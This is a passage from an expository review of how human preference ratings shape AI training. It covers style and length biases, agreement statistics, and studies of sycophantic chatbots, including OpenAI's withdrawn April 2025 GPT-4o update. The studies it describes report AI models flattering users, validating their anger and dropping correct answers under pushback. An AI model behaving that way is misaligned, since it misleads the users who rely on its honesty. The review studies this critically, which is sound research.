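Developers can't remove this influence by telling raters to ignore the model's abilities, because caution is sensible if the model really is clumsy. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally judge by what the model will be able to do after training, which may be well short of perfection. They illustrated this with simulated raters and a simulated agent that sometimes moved at random while crossing a grid with a dangerous cliff. When half the agent's moves were random, training on the choices of raters who correctly assumed this gave an average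 result of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed no random moves. Accurate beliefs seem to help in general, as the correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. At the 10% level, assuming no random moves gave a better result.

A rater who thinks a model invents court cases may prefer the reply that sends the user to a lawyer, while a rater who trusts the model may prefer a direct answer. The click doesn't record either belief, so the developer may mistake distrust of this model for a general preference for caution. Beliefs about what the rating is for and who wrote the text can matter too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research in which people rated identical texts much more highly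 when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI".

Raters also form beliefs from what they see on the screen. On SEAL Showdown, users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after the statistical model controlled for length and formatting. They probably didn't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought, although some other difference between slow and fast models might explain the preference.

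### Length, layout and tone

People often prefer longer answers. On SEAL Showdown, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a winner. But in the data of Bansal and colleagues, where answers were short, chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

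Longer answers usually contain more headings, lists and bold text, and may also contain more useful information. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate these influences using 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They found that a typical difference in bold text (one standard deviation) went with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold alone. That fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they also included length and language. The table shows what three of the final estimates would mean for two otherwise evenly matched answers:

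| Answer A has, by one standard deviation | Change in A's odds | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small for any one vote, but they add up over thousands of votes and can separate models that are otherwise close. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjusted ranking that tries to remove them. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

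P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference in some feature, such as length, and g is how strongly votes follow that feature. The algorithm estimates g together with the models' scores, and the leaderboard ranks models by r. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. If style accounts for 0.3 of this, a gap of 0.1 remains, and the wordy model would be expected to win only about 52% of the time if both models wrote in the same style.

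Adjusting for style and language can change a ranking of models considerably. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all their measures of both, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48.

The new order is not necessarily more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from tests that don't depend on votes. Among the 38 models they could match, the original ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.70 and the fully adjusted one at 0.64. The differences could be due to chance, and the index did not cover GPT-5.3. Still, if style had been hiding the models' real abilities, we would expect adjustment to bring the ranking closer to the index, and there is no sign that it did.

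Tone matters as well as layout. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an AI model classified the tone of chatbot answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. So voters don't simply want cheerfulness. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred answers in several datasets were slightly less human-like in tone, so people don't necessarily want an assistant to sound like a person either.

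A confident tone is more troubling because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers prompted models to write more or less assertively and found that paid raters, compared with experts, missed more factual errors as assertiveness increased. The experts were the researchers themselves, so the exact size of the gap deserves some caution. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), paid raters gave short answers with several major factual errors an average rating of 955, against 963 for short correct ones. On the study's chess-style scale, that difference predicts that the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time.

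More recent work suggests that AI models have this confident style by default. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared people and AI models trying to persuade quiz-takers, and found that the people used hedging words such as "perhaps" about 40% more often than the models did. The paper suggests that this style partly explains why quiz-takers followed the models' advice.

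### When a liking for style is a value

People can reasonably want clear, well-organised answers, so style can be part of an answer's quality, even though leaderboard adjustments can give the impression that quality is only what remains once style is removed. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. If bold text helps the baker find the warning about her rent, it has made the answer better for her.

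One way to tell a value from an error is to ask whether the rater likes the style itself or takes it as evidence of something else. A person who likes short answers because she reads on her phone has a good reason. Someone who picks the longer answer because he assumes it took more research is making an inference that may be wrong. A preference for confident phrasing usually rests on an inference too, since few people would want an answer they knew to be false to sound certain.

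Some of the Compar:IA results suggest that voters like formatting where it is useful. Code blocks, which set text apart in a box, were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on programming requests but 6% lower odds on writing tasks. A general preference for formatting would not explain that difference. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and call the analysis exploratory, so this evidence is tentative.

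Other results fit the idea that voters judge quality by formatting when they know little about the models. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. Perhaps voters relied on appearances until they had seen how each model handled a follow-up question. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who continue may be asking for different things.

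An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same content with randomly chosen formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such experiments, and suggest that leaderboards publish the original and adjusted rankings together in the meantime. If people still chose the formatted version after learning that the content was identical, that would be fairly good evidence that they valued the formatting.

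People who like detail still want only so much of it, and a reward model may not learn how much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained a language model using a reward model that had learned to score longer answers higher. The language model's answers became much longer than those the reward model had seen in training. A rater's preference for the longer of two answers doesn't show whether that rater would want one longer than both.

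## When people rate highly what serves them less well

Suppose the baker sincerely picks the flattering answer every time, whatever the layout or wording. Her rating passes the tests for stability and for irrelevant influences. But she rates the answer a minute after reading it, weeks before she finds out whether she can pay the rent, so her rating can reflect how the advice felt and how good it seemed, but not what it led to.

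Harm can also build up over a series of answers, none of which deserves a bad rating. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant about a love interest's ambiguous behaviour. The assistant replies that the love interest is probably just busy, which is kind and reasonable to hear once. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, and no rating of a single answer would have captured that harm.

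### A user with two sets of preferences

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this conflict mathematically for users of online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In the model, each user has an impulsive system, which responds to whatever is tempting at the moment, and a reflective system, whose preferences are based on whether an item is worth the time. When the next item is tempting enough, the user goes on to it even if, on reflection, they would rather stop. The company running the platform wants to serve its users, but it can observe only what they do.

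In a simple version, the reflective system would stop, but after each item the impulsive system continues with probability p. On average, the user then sees p / (1 − p) more items than she wanted, which is one extra item if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. The company sees a longer visit when p is 0.9 and could easily conclude that its content had improved.

A similar calculation applies to ratings. Suppose every rater would choose the blunt answer on reflection, but picks whichever answer feels better with probability p. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices would give these results:

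| Chance that feeling decides the choice | Flattering answer's lead in score | Same choice on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 58% |
| 70% | +0.85 | 58% |
| 90% | +2.20 | 82% |

In the last row, raters favour the flattering answer by a wide margin, even though nobody would choose it on reflection. These raters are also the most consistent, so a developer who screened raters by asking them to repeat their judgements would keep this group.

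Often the two systems lead a person to the same choice. A clear explanation, for example, is usually both more pleasant and more useful than a muddled one. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, whether a company helps its users by maximising engagement depends on how closely the appeal of its available content to one system matches its appeal to the other. For AI answers, the two kinds of appeal seem most likely to differ when the user needs criticism or has to do some of the work.

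The model assumes that the reflective system is the one to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can derive normative assumptions of this kind from behaviour alone. A person's reflective system could also be too strict, since an hour of enjoyable idleness isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Much of the evidence comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people in conflict with someone they know.

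In one experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts to a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that each author was in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either agreed with the forum or took the author's side. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the average for people who had the sycophantic AI, relative to those who had the other one:

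| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The 9% is about half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer who trained on these ratings would make the model more sycophantic, and its users would become less willing to apologise.

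But the comparison is less fair than it looks. In the second experiment, the 9% is the difference between a version of GPT-4o told to treat the user's actions as justified and one told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. Those people had good reason to rate an AI that blamed them lower, and may have had little to apologise for. Willingness to repair was also only an intention stated just after the conversation.

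In their comments, participants described the AI as objective or fair about as often when it was sycophantic as when it was not. This suggests that they weren't simply looking for praise. Some may have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. If so, their ratings were based on a false belief about the AI and were mistaken by their own standards.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a better comparison, a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their experiments, 500 people described a personal situation and had three exchanges with each of three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with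 the third it would have received in an even split.

The people who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another experiment, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So people seem able to separate comfort from information when a researcher asks about each, but a single choice between two answers records only their overall preference.

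The same team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations with one of the three AIs, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People who talked to the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people who talked to the neutral one. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

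The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the AI that condemned people, although the two teams measured different things.

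### An accurate assistant that people liked less

An assistant that disagrees with users can also lose their approval when nobody's relationships are at stake. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personalities. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. Two sycophantic versions agreed with the user, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

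The researchers tested each version on neutral questions, then on separate questions in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Finally, 198 people used one of the versions for feedback on two emails they had written, and an AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
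| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The versions had about the same knowledge, but the sycophantic ones abandoned correct answers when the user objected. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

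No participant had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong ones. The policy questions have no agreed answer, and the accuracy scores come from conversations with a simulated user. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that they did not vary agreement and tone separately, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement with them.

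The ratings may even have been right for the conversations people had. In the email study, users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the final emails were not detectably better. An assistant that seems less respectful and brings no measurable benefit deserves a lower rating. The objective version's reliability would matter when a user argued for something false, for example if the baker insisted that her rent was only 20% of her projected sales. Users who never do this can't take that reliability into account in their ratings.

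Neither sycophantic version received significantly higher ratings than the baseline, which suggests that approval rewards sycophancy only up to a point. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests, so perhaps agreeing more could not raise ratings further.

People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. That could benefit someone who had been too confident, but the study can't show whether these people had been.

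### A planning aid that felt like extra work

People can also underrate help because it makes them do more work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs with an AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client's company. About half the workers had a planning aid, for the first brief only. Before the AI drafted anything, the aid prompted them to specify their message, their reader and what they wanted the reader to do, and then to choose an approach and a structure.

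| Result | With the aid on the first brief | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load of the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Average time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |

Workers with the aid wrote better first briefs, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But they rated the AI's helpfulness about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale, and they felt less in control. A company that chose between the two interfaces by asking users how helpful the AI was would have dropped the one that produced better work.

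An AI judge gave the scores, and it agreed only moderately with people. Human raters who scored 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage, about 0.44 points. They saw the briefs with headings and layout, while the AI judge saw only plain text. Briefs written with the aid had more visible headings, so part of the advantage they found may come from a preference for formatting. The recall figures are less certain because only about half of the workers returned for the test, and the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance.

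The AI judge's scores showed only a small improvement. A random brief written with the aid would score higher than a random one written without it about 58% of the time. The aid also added more than eleven minutes to a task that otherwise took sixteen. Users might reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the extra time, which would make "less helpful" a sensible answer. Some complained that they had to specify everything at the start, or that they wanted more help with revising.

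When the workers rated the AI's helpfulness, they could not have known how the aid would affect their second brief. Neither group had the aid for that brief, and both took about the same time, but the workers who had used it earlier still scored 0.07 points higher. They also gave the AI clearer goals and broke the task into more definite steps, so they seem to have learned something from the aid. The second brief is better evidence than the first that a rating missed a benefit, because the improvement took no extra time.

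### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On a much larger scale, OpenAI encountered the difference between what people approve of and what benefits them. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

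According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and described no test that isolated the effect of the clicks, so they probably contributed to the problem but have not been shown to be its only cause.

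OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The results of its offline tests, which run on prepared examples, looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. It relied on the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

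The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it shared any bias those ratings had towards flattery. The expert testers instead judged the model by how OpenAI had said it should behave.

OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second post, it committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

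OpenAI released the update partly because users approved of it, and reversed it partly because users objected, after monitoring their feedback and other signals over the weekend. Users may have enjoyed the flattery in a short trial but tired of it after two days. Or those who liked it may have clicked thumbs-up while those who hated it complained elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues note that users also complain when an assistant becomes cold, so removing all the warmth would not have satisfied them either.

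### Who may say that a rating is mistaken

Someone who rates an answer highly because it made her feel understood may be accurately reporting what she valued. Respect and ease are worth having, and a person describing a painful situation may need them more than advice. In the choice experiment, participants who preferred the sycophantic AI gave plausible reasons and didn't claim that its advice was especially good. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, though, 228 people said how important various kinds of support would be to them in a conversation about a personal situation. They considered emotional support much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. So what people say they want from an AI differs from what many choose after trying it, and we can't assume that what they say beforehand better reflects what they value.

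We can call a rating mistaken only by some standard, and the case is strongest when the rater accepts that standard. Kewenig and colleagues offered a £20 bonus for each of the five best briefs on each topic, so their participants had a reason to care about quality. If the aid improved the briefs more than participants realised, they misjudged something that mattered to them. But they still had to decide for themselves how much time a better brief was worth.

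The Reddit forum's verdict has less authority over the person who rates the answer. She might understand the forum's reasons and still think she behaved well. But the other person in the conflict may deserve an apology and has no chance to rate the AI's advice. A user's rating could reflect her own values perfectly and still be a poor guide to what an assistant should say, because the answer also affects other people.

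Users can also judge their own habits. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool that sorted people's past requests to ChatGPT or Claude into requests for a verdict, such as "Is this relationship right for me?", and requests for help in reaching one, such as asking for arguments on both sides. Fifty-two people ran the tool on their histories, which contained about 140,000 messages. Only 12 had correctly named their most common type of request beforehand. Afterwards, 51 accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One felt "a little gross" about how often they had asked what to do.

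These people presumably found many of the answers useful at the time, so their discomfort suggests that a series of satisfying answers can lead to a habit the person doesn't endorse. But the group as a whole was divided. When asked what they would change, 19 of the 52 said they would ask for verdicts less. In general, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less than they wanted. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own reasoning, which was the most common answer.

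The tool's names for the two kinds of request, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", may have encouraged the discomfort, since few people would be proud of the first. The researchers did not check whether anyone's behaviour changed. Still, *LLMs as Oracles* cites a large analysis of real conversations which found that users can rate interactions more highly when the AI makes a judgement for them, such as when it writes a sensitive personal message word for word. If that is common, developers who rely on ratings will encourage a habit that some users would rather not have.

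A company that overrules its users' ratings needs a better reason than its own idea of a good life, especially as it may profit from the decision. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose. An assistant could offer one mode that carries out requests, another that thinks problems through with users, and a coaching mode that challenges them. The coach would explain its objections in terms of what users had said they wanted, and they could always overrule it. Developers would train and test at least one widely available mode on later outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards users' goals. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism would remain, because the default setting and the names of the modes would still steer people. Measuring later outcomes would also require collecting more private information.

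Letting people choose may not be enough, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. However, 45% chose one of the others, and participants chose after three exchanges with each AI, without being told how the three differed. People might choose differently if they picked a mode in advance, knowing what it was for.

The baker could switch on the coach on Monday because she knows that praise sways her, then give its first blunt answer a thumbs-down on Tuesday. A developer who trains on her clicks will act on the thumbs-down. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's terms, Monday's choice came from the reflective system, and the developer would serve her better by keeping the coach blunt. But she may have learned something by Tuesday, for instance that the coach was rude or had misread her rent figures, and the developer couldn't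 tell this from the thumbs-down alone.

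## What disagreement between raters shows

Suppose ten people compare the baker's two answers, and six pick the flattering one while four pick the blunt one. Some of them may have clicked without reading. The request may be ambiguous, because the baker asked for feedback without saying whether she had already signed the lease. If the instructions ask which answer is more helpful, one rater may take "helpful" to mean encouraging and another informative. Or all ten may understand the question the same way but differ in how much they value honesty.

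A 6–4 split between raters looks the same whatever caused it, but the right response depends on the cause. A developer can remove careless raters, clarify an ambiguous request or define "helpful". If the raters disagree because they have different values, there is no mistake to correct.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but only 2 of those are the same. They agree on these 2 and on 82 harmless ones, which is 84% agreement. But if each had picked 10 answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

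kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If each rater had marked half the answers as harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports this problem among three AI judges, which often agreed in one category mainly because nearly every answer got the same label. Two common variants are weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters.

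For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its most common form,

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Suppose one rater gives three answers 4, 5 and 3, and another gives them 2, 3 and 1. The variance between answers is 1, the variance between raters is 2, and there is no residual variance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore only 0.33, even though both raters rank the answers in the same order. So a low ICC may mean only that some raters are harsher than others. The ICC also falls when all the answers are about equally good, because the variance between answers is then small.

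### How much raters agree

In 2022, raters agreed about 63% of the time in Anthropic's preference data and about 73% of the time in InstructGPT's. If raters chose each option equally often, those rates would correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.26 and 0.46.

In more recent studies, agreement varies widely with what people judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts assessed AI answers meant to give emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far an answer soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. The last figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared the psychological depth of texts from reasoning and non-reasoning models, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.07.

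Raters could agree less as models improve, even if they are as careful as before, because two good answers are harder to choose between than a good one and a bad one. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against treating low agreement as evidence of poor data, and recommends that researchers also report how the labels were distributed.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers usually look for carelessness by including questions with obvious answers. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. Five of the 40 comments were plainly inoffensive, and the researchers removed anyone who got one of these wrong. Among those who remained, agreement within regions was only 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, although someone can pass easy checks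 and still skim the harder items. The researchers had also chosen many of the comments because they were likely to divide people.

An ambiguous item should divide other groups of raters too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from people and AI models across 14 studies. On texts that divided people, the models matched people's labels much less often and disagreed more with each other. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the labelling instructions. This is reasonable, since boredom can't explain the models' disagreement. But models learn from human writing, so they might also reproduce disagreements that come from people's values.

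To find out whether raters understand a criterion differently, researchers can ask about narrower qualities and see which ones predict each rater's overall preference. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* did this and found that the predictive qualities differed from rater to rater. One rater chose the reasoning models 70 to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred them overall only 37% of the time. The paper attributes the low agreement to raters weighting the criteria differently, not to random error. But the weights alone don't show whether someone who gives engagement a lot of weight thinks "better" means "more engaging", or knows the word is broader and simply cares about engagement most.

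### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied raters who had both relevant expertise and a shared rubric. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising together. Then they worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer, and scored it from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The table gives the ICC for five of them:

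| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Agreement below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers concerning ADHD. The difference was modest. Scores were about 0.60 points from their average for hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for ADHD.

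The scores for boundaries show that a rater can be consistent but measure something different from the other raters. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C explained in an interview that a high score required the answer to explicitly remind users that it came from an AI and not a professional. A scored whether the AI kept to a suitable role, so it was enough that the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Asking C to score the answers again would probably not have revealed this difference.

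Jafari and colleagues interviewed all three psychiatrists and concluded that they had different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B worried about answers so cold that the person would close the chat and never try again. C put more weight on culture and on how little an AI knows about the user's circumstances. The researchers doubt that more discussion of the rubric would help the psychiatrists agree, because at least one of them would have to give up a defensible view.

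They may be right, but some of the disagreement over boundaries could come from the wording. The factor was called "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", and C seems to have taken "ethical disclaimers" literally. It would help to ask separately whether an answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it should. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on the first question, and any disagreement on the second would be about values.

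The interviews took place after the scoring, and people often give plausible reasons for their judgements that aren't the real ones. C's explanation is more convincing than most because it fits such a regular pattern. Checking whether C's other 28 scores went to answers that did contain a reminder would test it directly. The broader claim that C was a strict rater is less secure. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, so C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm should mean that C considered the answers almost harmless, but the paper interprets it as a sign that C saw more harm.

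The low ICCs also partly reflect differences in harshness, since A's scores averaged about half a point higher than C's. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study can't show how much a psychiatrist's score would have changed on a second rating of the same answer.

### Disputed pairs and reward models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreement over more ordinary requests. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. The most common included:

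| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A user gave the model an ambiguous request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer was written as a robust and scalable server introducing itself, and the other imitated the program's command line. Both are reasonable interpretations.

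Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. But they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. When two answers differ in length, one can always attribute the disagreement to length, so a rater who missed a mistake in the longer answer might look like someone who enjoys detail. The researchers agreed only moderately when labeling the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

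Their results on reward models don't depend on these labels. Developers often keep only the majority verdict on each pair, so a 3–1 split leaves the same record as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the majority verdicts in HelpSteer2 and measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers:

| How people judged the pair | Gap in the model's scores |
|---|---|
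| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| They disagreed | 1.22 |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most of them called it a tie | 0.86 |

The model scored the pairs that raters disagreed about most nearly as decisively as those they agreed on. A language model trained on its scores would therefore learn to satisfy one side. The researchers found much the same problem when they trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority verdict.

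Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would lose some information about disagreement, because it gives two answers equal scores both when half the raters love each one and when nobody cares which wins. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair chosen at random, these models had a 0.16 higher probability of correctly identifying the disputed one than standard models did. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains AI judges to predict how people's preferences are distributed instead of a single correct verdict.

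### When instructions raise agreement

Clearer instructions can make raters agree more often. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge AI answers to questions about images. In pilot tests, some raters objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told raters to focus on major errors and omissions that were objectively wrong, the share of cases in which all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. The researchers' measure of agreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%.

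Some of the first increase might come from chance agreement. Raters who ignore small faults will call more answers correct, so they will agree more often even if they judge independently. If three independent raters each call 85% of answers correct, they will be unanimous 62% of the time (0.85³ + 0.15³), and if they each call 91% correct, this rises to 75%. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since experts surely agree about blatant errors, but ruling out chance agreement would require a chance-corrected measure.

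Yasunaga and colleagues did not test whether validity also rose. It probably did for correctness, because whether the liquid was water or oil had little bearing on the answer's quality. For preferences, it depends on what the developer wants to measure. A rater who has learned to look for major, objective errors may stop reporting that she finds an answer patronising. She would then agree more with other raters, but her verdicts would reveal less about what she values, as with the detailed rules for classifying television violence.

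AI judges can also apply a definition consistently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three AI models a detailed written definition of harmful intent and compared them with three human raters. For conversations about non-violent crime, the models were not unanimous in 84 cases per 1,000, compared with 301 for the human raters. For harassment, the difference was small (38 compared with 43). The paper also identifies two systematic mistakes by the human raters, so the models may have agreed more partly because they were more accurate. But models that read the same definition and learned from similar data may also make the same mistakes, which agreement between them would not reveal.

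### Whether raters' values predict their ratings

If raters disagree because they hold different values, measuring those values separately should help predict their ratings. There is little evidence on this so far, and most of the effects found are small.

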